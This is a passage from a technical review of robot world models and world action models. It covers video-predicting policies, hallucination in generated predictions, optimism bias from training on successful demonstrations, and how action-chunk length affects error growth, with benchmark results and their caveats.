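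Each cycle takes about half a second on a workstation graphics card, during which the cup on the belt moves 10 centimetres. Li and colleagues also warn that a model with a long history can learn the usual course of a task too well, and may do badly when a person undoes part of the work. So the network may respond incorrectly even when its context includes a real image.

### Generating video and actions together

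DreamZero, NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter WAM, doesn't have separate stages for video and action. It starts with random numbers for both and removes the noise from both at once, so that each can influence the other. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, note that the joint prediction can still be written as a product,

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) · p(actions | video, past),

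which has the same form as LingBot-VA's two stages. They chose a single process because they expected it to keep the movements closer to the frames.

DreamZero treats its context much as LingBot-VA does. While the arm carries out a chunk, the program encodes the real camera images, writes them into the context and discards the generated video. DreamZero stores only images in this history, whereas LingBot-VA also stores actions. It receives the arm's measured joint positions separately with each prediction. Its visual memory covers 6.6 seconds, so it can't use an image from the start of a long task.

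The main tests used AgiBot G1 robots in places and with objects absent from the training data. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero and the competing VLAs on the same data, about 500 hours of remotely operated robot work. Each model made 80 attempts at familiar kinds of task and 80 at new ones, such as ironing or untying shoelaces.

| Average task progress | DreamZero | Best pretrained VLA |
|---|---|---|
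| Familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| New tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |

These figures include credit for partly completed tasks. Ye and colleagues also counted complete successes on new tasks with a Franka arm. There, DreamZero made 49 percent progress but finished only 22.5 percent of its attempts, while the two VLAs finished 12.5 and 7.5 percent.

Adding video without motor commands also helped. After training on 12 minutes of video of people performing nine of the new tasks, DreamZero's progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 percent. Twenty minutes of video from another robot raised it to 55.4 percent. The standard errors are 8 to 10 percentage points, so the size of these gains is uncertain, but the results support the idea that a robot can learn part of a task from images alone.

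Most of DreamZero's failures began when it generated a wrong video, which the arm then followed closely. A version with 5 billion parameters hallucinated more and made 21 percent progress on simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with 50 percent for the large version after the same shortened training. Engineers can watch the generated video to see where such a failure began.

The model is slow because it is so large. A simple implementation needed 5.7 seconds per chunk on one graphics processor. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds on two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors, partly by removing the noise in one pass instead of four. Using one pass lowered progress on a table-clearing task from 83 to 52 percent, but progress reached 74 percent when they trained the model to choose actions while the video was still noisy.

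### Treating the video as an example

If the arm follows every generated frame, it also follows the inaccurate ones. *Say, Dream, and Act* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the action network a generated video as an example of how the task might go, alongside the real camera images. The video covers the whole task in 93 frames, however long the task takes, so its frames don't correspond to particular motor commands. At each step, the network compares the real images with the example and outputs a new action chunk. If the generated cup is 2 centimetres too far to the left, the network can still aim at the cup in the camera image.

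The video model first needed training on the robot's own surroundings. Without that training, one generated video replaced the robot's gripper with a different type, probably one common in the model's training data. Even a single noise-removal pass with the unmodified model took 11 seconds, during which the cup on the belt would travel two metres. A video this slow to generate can serve as an example for a stationary scene but can't keep up with moving objects.

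The system succeeded in 98.2 percent of attempts on LIBERO, where π0.5 reaches about 97 percent. Gu and colleagues did not test the same action network without the generated video, so the video may have been a useful example, or the network may have relied mostly on the real images.

### Choosing among simulated actions

A world model that takes actions as input lets a robot compare several options before the arm moves. A planner proposes candidate action chunks, the model predicts the outcome of each, and a scoring rule selects the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. The score can also include reliability or danger. Many planners then generate more candidates similar to the best ones and repeat the process. The robot carries out the first actions, takes a new image and starts again. Deep Visual Foresight and PlaNet both planned by search.

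Suppose the planner is considering closing the gripper on the cup after 0.6 seconds at 8, 12 or 16 centimetres along the belt. The model has learned that the belt runs at 20 centimetres per second, so it predicts the cup will be at 12 centimetres, and the planner chooses that option. If the belt's speed has just doubled, the cup will be at 24 centimetres, and the three options miss by 16, 12 and 8 centimetres. The planner has rejected the closest option, 16 centimetres, because all three predictions contained the same error. Adding more candidates wouldn't help, and it can make the choice worse by raising the chance that one of them looks good only because of a prediction error.

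Search also takes time. If each prediction took 0.15 seconds, a hundred in sequence would take 15 seconds. Planners reduce this time by running predictions in parallel or by predicting compact latent states instead of video. Ye and colleagues argue that matching DreamZero's seven predictions a second would still be hard with search. Their examples of models that need such a search are V-JEPA 2, which predicts latent states, and PointWorld, which predicts how points move in 3D.

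*World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that tests world models by letting agents plan with them, found that visual quality does not guarantee task success. It mattered more that the predicted scene responded accurately to the agent's actions. This makes sense when a planner searches over candidate actions, because it has to rank them correctly. For example, a blurry prediction that distinguishes a successful grasp from a miss is more useful for ranking than a sharp one that shows success every time.

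Results from the other routes fit this finding. When Li and colleagues reduced LingBot-VA's noise-removal passes for video from 25 to 15, success fell only from 92.93 to 92.91 percent. DreamZero's larger model made better videos and performed better, but the failures Ye and colleagues describe came from wrong events in the video, which a sharper picture would not have corrected.

### Does a robot need to imagine the future while it runs?

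A WAM's performance could come from learning to predict video during training or from generating video while the robot moves. Most WAMs do both, so comparing them with VLAs can't separate the two effects. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns from video prediction but generates no video at run time. During training, the action and video parts both use the current image, but the action part can't access the future frames. Video prediction can therefore be left out at run time without depriving the action part of an input.

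Yuan and colleagues compared this model with three variants that used the same base network and training data. The table gives their success rates in simulation.

| Variant | Video at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Generated with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

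Leaving out the video training lowered scores by 8 percentage points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Scores did not fall on RoboTwin when the generation was left out at run time, and they fell by less than one point on LIBERO. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may be useful mainly for what the network learns from it during training.

Overall scores on RoboTwin were nearly tied, but results differed greatly on three tasks. The two variants that generated video did much worse than Fast-WAM at pressing a stapler and placing a can in a basket, and the joint variant almost always failed to open a microwave. These losses cancelled out a small gain on the other 47 tasks, where both variants averaged about one percentage point higher than Fast-WAM.

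Yuan and colleagues tested four variants on one real-robot task, folding towels, after training them on 60 hours of demonstrations. The variant without video training succeeded in 10 percent of attempts. The video-first variant had the highest success rate of the four, but Fast-WAM finished faster. The pretrained π0.5 succeeded more often and finished faster than all four.

The conference version of the LingBot-VA paper reached the opposite conclusion. When Li and colleagues removed the video-prediction stage and used video only as a training signal, RoboTwin success fell from 92.93 to 48.31 percent. The lack of predicted video can hardly explain the whole drop, because Fast-WAM's variant without any video training still reached 82.8 percent in the same benchmark's fixed scenes, and π0.5 reached 82.7. LingBot-VA's action part was designed to work from predicted frames, so removing them took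 away its main input. The experiment shows that LingBot-VA needs its generated future, but not that robots in general need one.

In An and colleagues' experiment with Fast-WAM's joint variant, success rose when feedback corrected the predicted futures, which more directly supports using predictions at run time. The result suggests that the value of a generated future depends partly on whether the system corrects it and how the system uses it.

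The Fast-WAM comparison lacked several conditions that might favour imagination. Its models worked from the current image without a stored history, and the benchmarks resembled the training data. DreamZero was tested on new tasks, but those results don't isolate the effect of imagination, because the VLAs it was compared with had neither video training nor generated video. A fair test would train DreamZero and a version without run-time video in the same way, then try both on tasks neither had seen.

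Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds per chunk, during which the cup on the belt moves about 4 centimetres. The video-first variant takes 810 milliseconds, and the cup moves about 16 centimetres. Fast-WAM's trained video part could still generate frames in the background for checking the grasp, but it predicts them from the current image and the instruction, not from the actions the robot has chosen. The frames would show one plausible way of picking up the cup, so a difference from the next photograph might only mean that the arm was picking it up another way.

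## Where and why do generated predictions go wrong?

In a world model that generates video, an encoder turns the camera image into a latent state, a dynamics model predicts how that state will change given the robot's actions, and a decoder turns the predicted state into a frame. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) traces false predictions to three faults: the encoder encodes the scene incorrectly, the dynamics model fails to account for the action, or the sequence of frames becomes physically impossible.

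### Three kinds of hallucination

A perceptual hallucination occurs before any prediction begins, when the encoder misrepresents the current image. If the training images show only upright cups, the encoder may represent a cup lying on its side on the belt as an upright cup in the same place. Even a perfect dynamics model would then predict the wrong grasp, because it starts from the wrong orientation. In Hansen and Wang's example, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the player and the goal in the right positions but with the walls of a maze from its training data.

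A model can also predict the same outcome whatever the action. For example, a planner might test closing the gripper at 8, 12 and 16 centimetres along the belt and get the same video of a rising cup each time. Hansen and Wang tested for this fault by swapping actions between unrelated sequences and measuring how much the prediction error grew. They classed the actions as ignored if the error grew by less than 10 percent.

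Scene divergence develops over many frames. The model may correctly show the cup slipping out of the fingers, then show it back in the grasp a few frames later. In Hansen and Wang's example, the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point is scored. They classed a scene as divergent when the generated frames matched the true ones no better than a frozen copy of the last real image did.

### Warning signals inside the model

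To study these faults, Hansen and Wang built MMBench2, a collection of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks that include robot arms, walking figures and arcade games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, following the design of Dreamer 4, a recent successor to Dreamer. They then looked for signs that a prediction may be wrong that can be computed from the model alone, before a camera image is available for comparison.

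One sign is the re-encoding residual. The program decodes the predicted latent state ẑ into a frame, encodes that frame again, and measures the distance between the two latent states:

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

An ordinary cup is almost unchanged after encoding and decoding, but something the encoder cannot represent well, such as a cup fused with a finger, comes out different. This difference, the residual, involves no measurement of the world, so it may not show that a well-formed cup is in the wrong place.

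The model generates each frame by removing noise in several passes, each of which produces an estimate of the finished latent state. The second signal, instability, is how much this estimate still changes during the later passes. The third signal is how far the results spread when the program repeats the prediction with the same history and action but different random starting numbers (seeds).

All three signals rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by the typical change in the latent state from one frame to the next. For example, if predictions from different seeds differ by 3 units for a cup on a moving belt, where the scene changes by 6 units per frame, the score is 0.5. If they differ by only 1 unit for a cup on a table, where the scene changes by 0.5 units per frame, the score is 2, which is a stronger warning.

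On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the real error, where 1 would mean the signal ranked the sequences in exactly the right order. Hansen and Wang also tested how well the signals separated tasks with a fault from tasks without it. In the table, 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | Ignored action | Divergent scene |
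|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Disagreement between seeds | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Scene motion alone predicts divergence as well as the signals do. This is probably largely because divergence is defined relative to a frozen image, which is hard to beat when almost nothing moves. The correlation of 0.80 uses the same baseline, so it may also come partly from motion. The signals have a clearer advantage in detecting ignored actions, but each responds about equally to both faults, so an alarm would not show which stage of the model had failed.

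### Predictions compared with real robots

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests world models against recordings of real robots and human hands. The recordings show people and a robot policy picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The episodes that people performed last about two minutes each, and about 40 percent of the attempts in them fail. A model receives the first image and all the recorded actions, and has to generate the rest of the episode. Because the real robot carried out the same actions, any difference in the outcome is the model's error.

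In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and picks up nothing, while the prediction shows it lifting the fruit. A vision-language model scores such outcomes automatically by checking the generated frame against statements about the real one, such as "The banana is on the table." Other scores measure whether the arm and the objects are in the right places and look right. In a test with 119 people, the scores matched human preferences in 88 to 93 percent of comparisons.

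The table shows results for the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score averages outcome, position and appearance.

| Model | Parameters | Outcome, first 30 s | Outcome, full episode | Overall, first 30 s | Overall, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 2 billion | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| IRASim | 0.7 billion | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
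| DreamDojo | 2 billion | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 16 billion | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |

These outcome scores may make the models look better than they are. In the fruit task, the statements can cover every visible piece of fruit, so a model gets credit for leaving untouched pieces where they were.

Every model predicted the arm's position more accurately than that of the object it was handling. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. The gap makes sense because the model receives the arm's movements as input but has to predict how the object responds. On the belt, such a model would show the fingers closing in the right place, but with the cup between them when it is actually further along.

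Over full episodes, Cosmos 3's overall score fell by half, while GE-Sim 2.0's fell by about a seventh. This test is harsher than what most robots face, because the models ran for two minutes on their own output. By contrast, LingBot-VA and DreamZero replace generated frames with real ones after every chunk. GE-Sim 2.0 was the only one of the five models to receive the gripper's planned path as a drawing matched to each camera view, which may have helped it keep the arm in the right place. But the models also differ in architecture, memory and pretraining, so Duan and colleagues don't attribute its lead to any single feature.

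### Why models predict too much success

Yang and colleagues use the name optimism bias for the tendency to predict success that a model learns from mostly successful demonstrations. They suggest that its prediction behaves like a product of two factors:

p(video | image, action) ∝ p_prior(video | image) · p_residual(video | image, action).

The prior describes what usually follows an image like the current one, and the action factor adds the influence of the action. Suppose that, of the recordings that begin with a cup on the belt, 98 percent end with the cup lifted, so the prior favours a lift by 49 to 1. If the gripper closes in the wrong place, the action factor might favour a miss by 10 to 1. The product still favours a lift by 4.9 to 1, so about 83 percent of the generated videos would show one.

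Xu and colleagues prove that a model that ignores actions can fit the training data as well as one that uses them, if the situation determines the action in every recording. Suppose the demonstrator always closed the gripper at 12 centimetres when the cup was at 12 centimetres. A model that predicts a lift from the photograph alone then fits the recordings as well as one that also uses the position where the fingers close. More generally, if every recorded action is a function a = π(x) of the situation x, then any predictor f(x, a) has the same training error as h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which doesn't use the action as an input. A real network may still learn the effects of actions from similar situations in which people acted differently.

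According to *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026), world action models have the same weakness in their training data, which consists mostly of successes.

Yang and colleagues tested for the bias by altering successful actions, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too early, and checking whether the generated video showed a failure. The 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo showed a failure in 48.7 percent of cases. It was then trained further on demonstrations from one humanoid robot, nearly all of them successful. Its score for completing normal tasks rose from 14 to 92 percent, but the share of altered actions for which it showed a failure fell to 23.1 percent.

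These percentages are rough. They are consistent with a test set of about 39 videos per model, and Yang and colleagues inferred from basic physics that the altered actions would fail, without running them. When Xu and colleagues simulated actions with the same types of alteration at several strengths, 1,196 of 1,680 still succeeded. Some of the predictions that Yang and colleagues counted as optimistic may therefore have been correct.

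Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by running every altered action and recording the outcome. They then trained a model of their Franka arm's cup task on 90 of the failures and on successful runs. When the model was trained on successes alone, 27 of 30 predictions for new failing movements were closer to success by their image-similarity measure. When the failures were included, 10 of 30 were. This is direct evidence that the missing failures cause much of the bias, at least for one arm and one task.

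A model can also lower its rate of false successes by predicting failure for everything. On a group of long simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' repaired model gave a high success score to only 2.5 percent of failed runs, but it also gave a low score to 99 percent of successful runs. A useful test therefore has to include actions that work.

Hansen and Wang's warning signals may be weakest at detecting false success. If nearly every training video ends with a lifted cup, the encoder represents a lifted cup best. A wrongly predicted lift would then change little when re-encoded, the estimate could settle quickly, and every seed could produce the same prediction. MMBench2 contains random actions, deliberately disturbed expert actions and human play, so a model trained on it has been given many examples of failure. Results from MMBench2 therefore don't establish how the signals would perform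 on a model trained almost entirely on successes.

### Is hallucination mainly a matter of data?

Hansen and Wang argue that all three faults arise mainly because the training data cover some situations and actions too thinly. In their collection, the 20 tasks with the most video supply 26 percent of the frames, and the 20 with the least supply 0.7 percent. When they continued training with every task sampled equally often, all three warning signals fell and the model responded more strongly to actions. Training the dynamics model further with the old sampling hardly changed its response to actions, so the improvement came from the rebalancing.

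They also adapted the model to ten new environments, using 50 trajectories from each. These trajectories are "real" in the sense that they come from the environment rather than the model, but the environments are simulated. Adaptation reduced the encoder and decoder's error in reproducing the new scenes from the equivalent of about 14 percent of the brightness range per pixel to below 2 percent. Hansen and Wang then had a planner perform the new tasks with each version of the model.

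| Source of the 50 trajectories | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No new data | 0.28 |
| No actions at all | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen for a high re-encoding residual | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | 0.36 |
| Human play | 0.36 |
| All of these together | 0.39 |

Actions chosen using the warning signal achieved 90 percent of the score obtained with expert data, without anyone demonstrating the task. This supports the coverage argument, but each score comes from only three attempts per task, and the differences near the bottom of the table could be due to chance.

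In the idle-data row, video recorded with no actions was enough to repair the encoder, but the planner did worse with the resulting model than with no new data. A robot that watches the belt without moving can learn what the cups look like, but not what happens when its fingers close in the wrong place.

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) argues, from theory and simulated experiments, that a world model is limited by which consequences of actions its training data explain, and that more data help mainly when they add such consequences. *OnlineWM* (2026) reports that models follow actions better after training on examples chosen to show what a different action would have done. Xu and colleagues compared training on two sets of 140 failures. They made one set by altering successful demonstrations partway through, so that a success and a failure shared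 the same beginning, and took the other from a robot policy's own mistakes. After equal training, the model's average score was 0.124 higher for successful actions than for failing ones with the altered demonstrations, and 0.014 higher with the policy's mistakes. The test also used altered demonstrations, which favoured the first set.

The encoder's errors may be the easiest to remove with more data. Hansen and Wang tested four publicly available encoders that other groups had trained on far larger collections of images and video. These encoders reproduced the ten new environments about as well as the familiar ones. Encoding errors may therefore be a smaller problem for a robot with a large pretrained video model than they were for the 350-million-parameter model, but the robot's dynamics model could still fail to account for actions.

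Studies of larger models disagree about whether size helps. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on the same mixture of 23 robot datasets. Error on held-out data fell smoothly as they used more computation, and they could forecast the quality of larger models from smaller ones. When a planner used the models to handle objects, it kept the gripper closed after a grasp only with models of at least 2 billion parameters. With smaller models, it often opened the gripper and dropped the object. Since the data mixture was the same, data coverage alone can't explain the difference. But RoboJEPA predicts one latent state without random sampling, so it isn't a generative model, and video generators may behave differently.

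Yang and colleagues found the opposite for failures. The 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo showed a failure in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with 48.7 percent for the 2-billion-parameter version. In the WorldOracle results, Cosmos 3 did much worse than GE-Sim 2.0, which has one-eighth as many parameters, although the two differ in many other ways. These findings can be consistent with RoboJEPA's, because a larger model may fit its training data more closely, which would lower its average error on ordinary recordings but also strengthen any bias toward success in the training data.

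Adding failed attempts to the training data has not solved the problem either. Duan and colleagues adapted the models to the AgiBot G2 with 30 hours of recordings in which about 20 percent of the attempts failed or were clumsy, but the best model still scored only 72.5 for outcomes in the first half minute. Some errors don't come from the training data. If the belt doubles its speed just after the camera takes the image, the model cannot predict the change from past videos and needs a new measurement.

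The evidence supports the claim that training data showing what different actions do in the same situation reduce false predictions, while more hours of successful attempts may not. This is narrower than Hansen and Wang's claim. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether poor coverage is the main cause of false predictions in models with billions of parameters on real robots.

### Errors that matter for control

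If the model predicts the wrong colour for the wall behind the belt, the robot can still pick up the cup. Wang and colleagues conclude from earlier latent-state models that a world model doesn't have to produce realistic images, as long as its internal state keeps the information needed for a decision. For grasping the cup, this information includes the cup's position and speed, and whether the fingers are touching it.

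Comparing whole images is a poor way to find errors in this information. Suppose the cup covers 1 percent of the image, and removing it changes each of those pixels by half the brightness range. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. A lamp that brightens every pixel by 5 percent of the range produces the same error, 0.05² = 0.0025.

Duan and colleagues therefore score appearance only around the arm and the handled objects. In one check, blurring the entire background of a real frame left the score at 100, while the same blur on the cup and arm in a pouring scene lowered it to 27.5. A prediction can also place the arm well but get the result wrong. In a drawer task, one prediction scored 80.8 for the positions of the arm and drawers, but showed a drawer open that the real robot had closed. This prediction showed failure where the robot succeeded, so a bias toward success doesn't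 explain every false outcome.

Contact is the hardest part to judge from images. *WorldGuide* (2026), which trains a world model on failures as well as successes, notes that a missed grasp or an early release may change the picture only slightly and still decide the outcome. If a gripper has one centimetre of clearance on each side, it still fits around the cup when it is 9 millimetres off centre, but at 11 millimetres one finger lands on the rim. In an image 1,280 pixels wide that shows one metre of belt, this 2-millimetre difference is less than 3 pixels. WorldOracle's position score deducts nothing for distances of up to 30 pixels, or more than 2 centimetres in such an image.

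## How long can a robot act before it looks again?

A robot can stop partway through an action chunk, take a new image and compute a new chunk, which roboticists call replanning. The execution horizon is the number of actions the robot carries out before switching to a new chunk. A longer horizon requires fewer calls to a slow model but gives errors more time to grow.

### How errors grow within a chunk

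Suppose that every action adds an error of w to the gripper's position relative to the cup, and that every step also multiplies the existing error by a factor g. If the error starts at zero, it is w after one step, gw + w after two, and after n steps

e(n) = w(1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1)) = w(g^n − 1)/(g − 1).

When g is exactly 1, the errors add up to nw. The table shows the error for w = 1 millimetre.

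| Actions without a new image | g = 0.9 | g = 1 | g = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.7 mm | 8 mm | 9.5 mm |
| 16 | 8.1 mm | 16 mm | 24 mm |
| 32 | 9.7 mm | 32 mm | 75 mm |
| 64 | 10.0 mm | 64 mm | 434 mm |

With g = 0.9, the error never exceeds the gripper's 10 millimetres of clearance, however long the chunk, but with g = 1.05 it exceeds that clearance at the ninth action. A model that made half the error per action would delay this only until the fifteenth.

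The value of g depends on the robot's controller and on what the robot touches. An arm that receives target positions damps errors, because the joint servos pull it towards each new target wherever it was before. If the commands are displacements, such as "2 millimetres to the left", nothing removes a past error and g is 1. Two closing fingers damp an error by pushing an off-centre cup towards the middle. A single fingertip pushing a box slightly off-centre amplifies the error, because the box turns and the next push lands further off-centre.

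A moving object can use up the clearance without any amplification. If the belt doubles its speed, the cup moves 4 millimetres further ahead of its predicted position during each 20-millisecond action, so after three actions it is 12 millimetres ahead.

### When feedback makes errors grow

A new image helps only if the policy responds to it correctly, and policies that learn from demonstrations often haven't learned how. Demonstrations cover only the situations that the demonstrator reached, so a mistake may put the policy in a situation it has never seen, where a second mistake is more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. For example, a policy that makes a mistake in one of every 1,000 familiar situations would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps if one mistake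 didn't make others more likely. With compounding, the worst case is an average of 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes.

A classic remedy is DAgger, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy runs, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the policy trains on these examples.

Robot arms are harder to control by imitation than tasks with a few distinct actions, because a policy can copy a demonstrator's choice of button exactly but can only approximate a position. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system damps errors by itself. The proof covers policies that compute one action at a time from the current state and respond smoothly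 to changes in that state. Any random noise they add must not depend on the state.

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose an arm left alone reduces an error to 0.9 of its size at each step. The demonstrations stay so close to the ideal path that they hardly show how to respond to an error, and the policy learns to move by 0.15 times the error in the wrong direction. With feedback at every step, the error is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05 each time, so it grows. The proof uses pairs of systems that can't be told apart using the demonstrations, where the right response for one makes the other unstable.

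Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this kind. A policy trained by ordinary regression built up large errors. A diffusion policy did better, especially when it carried out actions in chunks of four or eight. But in the long run, sending no commands led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth if the system damps errors by itself. If the policy in the simplified example makes its wrong response only at the start of each four-step chunk, the error changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9³ = 0.77 over the chunk, instead of 1.05⁴ = 1.22.

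The chunk length that the proof requires has the form

n > log(C)/log(1/ρ),

where ρ is the damping factor per step and C combines how sharply the policy reacts with how far an error can swell before it shrinks. With ρ = 0.9, the minimum is 22 steps for C = 10 and 44 for C = 100. Longer chunks bring little further benefit. The robot also has to carry out the chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first doesn't give this protection. The proof assumes that the policy would be stable in the dynamics it has implicitly learned, though these may be inaccurate.

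In a simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased success. A low-level controller tracked the commanded hand positions, which gave the system the damping the theory requires. Chunking made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such damping. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when a system amplifies errors by itself, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues recommend disturbing the demonstrator's movements in some recordings, so that the data also show how to recover.

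This theory supports long chunks more strongly for the gripper than for the cup, because the servos correct only the arm's own position.

### Measurements that disagree

*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the horizon using MetaWorld, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows the results for π0.5.

| Actions per chunk carried out | Success | Model calls per attempt |
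|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.5% | 20.4 |
| 20 | 61.4% | 10.8 |
| 30 | 56.1% | 8.0 |
| 40 | 54.5% | 6.0 |
| 50 | 48.7% | 5.2 |

The longest horizon needed about a quarter as many calls as the shortest but lowered success by 16 percentage points. Success also fell with longer horizons for two other VLAs: from 61.9 to 54.2 percent for SmolVLA over the same range, and from 68.5 percent with 4 actions to 44.0 percent with 32 for X-VLA.

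In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no such decline with Motus, a world action model. They trained it to predict 64 actions and varied how many the robot carried out before looking again. The table gives success rates on five hard RoboTwin tasks with randomised scenes, from 100 attempts at each task for each number of actions.

| Task | 16 actions | 32 actions | 48 actions | 64 actions |
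|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank blocks by size | 66% | 78% | 62% | 86% |
| Hang a mug | 42% | 35% | 26% | 33% |
| Place a mouse pad | 76% | 85% | 86% | 90% |
| Put an object in a cabinet | 67% | 67% | 66% | 75% |
| Scan an object | 86% | 93% | 85% | 86% |
| Average | 67.4% | 71.6% | 65.0% | 74.0% |

On the 45 easier tasks, 16 actions gave 85.6 percent and the three longer horizons between 88.5 and 88.9.

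The order was reversed on a real two-armed Unitree robot, which succeeded in 65.8 percent of attempts with 16 actions and 61.7 percent with 64, averaged over six tasks. But the longer horizon cut the average completion time from 84 to 39 seconds.

The real-robot result could be due to chance. The success rates are consistent with 20 attempts per task, which would mean 79 successes versus 74, each out of 120. The 16-action system may also have used the original Motus, which had learned to predict only 16 actions, so the systems could have differed in training as well as execution. The simulated averages have a standard error of about two percentage points, so the dip from 16 to 48 actions may be due to chance, but the nine-point gap between 48 and 64 is harder to explain that way.

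The two papers also tested different ranges. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran π0.5 on all 50 RoboTwin tasks and measured 48.8 percent success with 5 actions between observations, 57.8 percent with 25 and 53.4 percent with 50. Pan and colleagues' test of π0.5 started at 10 actions, so if success generally rises and then falls as the number of actions grows, their test could have covered only the fall. Their RoboTwin results fit this pattern, with success falling from 69.4 percent at 30 actions to 65.4 percent at 50. The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of time, because an action can last longer on one robot than on another.

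The best horizon depends on the model and its training as well as the task. When Nie and colleagues had π0.5 ring a bell in RoboTwin, its success rate peaked at a horizon of about 6 actions, fell by nearly 40 percentage points at about 25 and peaked again near 35. Motus rang the same bell in at least 97 percent of attempts at all four horizons tested.

### What longer training sequences add

Nie and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 to predict between 10 and 50 actions, but had each version carry out only 10 before replanning. Average success on six tasks rose from 57.2 percent when the model was trained to predict 10 actions to 77.9 percent when it was trained to predict 50. Learning to predict later actions evidently improved the first ten.

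With Motus carrying out 16 actions at a time, success on the five hard tasks rose from 54.2 percent with the original 16-action model to 67.4 percent with the 64-action model, but success on the easier tasks fell from 89.2 to 85.6 percent. Wang and colleagues had classed tasks as hard based on the original model's results, so the comparison on those tasks favoured any model with different weaknesses.

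They also trained the longer model on sequences that started anywhere in a demonstration, including near its end. Otherwise, the model would have learned mostly from early starting points. This change raised success with 64-action chunks from 68.0 to 74.0 percent on the hard tasks, so part of the good result for long horizons comes from training designed for them. A model without that training may do worse at 64 actions because of how it was trained rather than because it lacks feedback.

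### Changing plans and hesitating

Short horizons also cause problems because a generative policy draws a new sample at every call. Suppose the policy is equally likely to steer the robot left or right around an obstacle. If the robot's progress so far doesn't influence the choice, four calls in a row will choose the same side only one time in eight. A robot that switches sides halfway may hit the obstacle. Executing one long chunk prevents this switching because all the actions come from the same sample.

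*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures in diffusion policies that received only the two latest images. In a simulated kitchen, an arm approached a light switch, turned towards a knob and collided. In a furniture task, the arm kept aligning a table leg without inserting it. Both simulations paused while the model computed, so slow computation can't have caused the failures.

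Zeng and colleagues attribute the failures to people's use of memory. A person may pause for a second before inserting the leg, and nearly identical images don't show how much of the pause has passed. A policy that looks at every step can therefore keep pausing, while a long chunk of actions includes the end of the pause and the movement after it.

One test of this replaced the human demonstrator with a program that chose actions from the latest situation alone. With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the robot took more actions before looking again. With the program's demonstrations, success was highest at or near one action. When the program also paused and repeated alignment movements in the furniture task, success again rose and then fell.

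Giving the policy more images had a similar effect to removing the demonstrator's memory. The next table shows success on two real-world tasks that require two arms: tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a bag barely larger than the slip.

| Images the policy receives | Pill, 2 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Bag, 2 actions | Bag, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
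| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With two images, the longer horizon did better on both tasks. The shorter horizon did better with eight images, and that combination had the highest success rates overall. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but the reversal appeared in both tasks and in the simulations. Motus may benefit from long horizons partly because it computes its chunks from the current image without a stored history. Models that keep a history, such as LingBot-VA and DreamZero, might do well with shorter horizons, though Zeng and colleagues didn't test such models.

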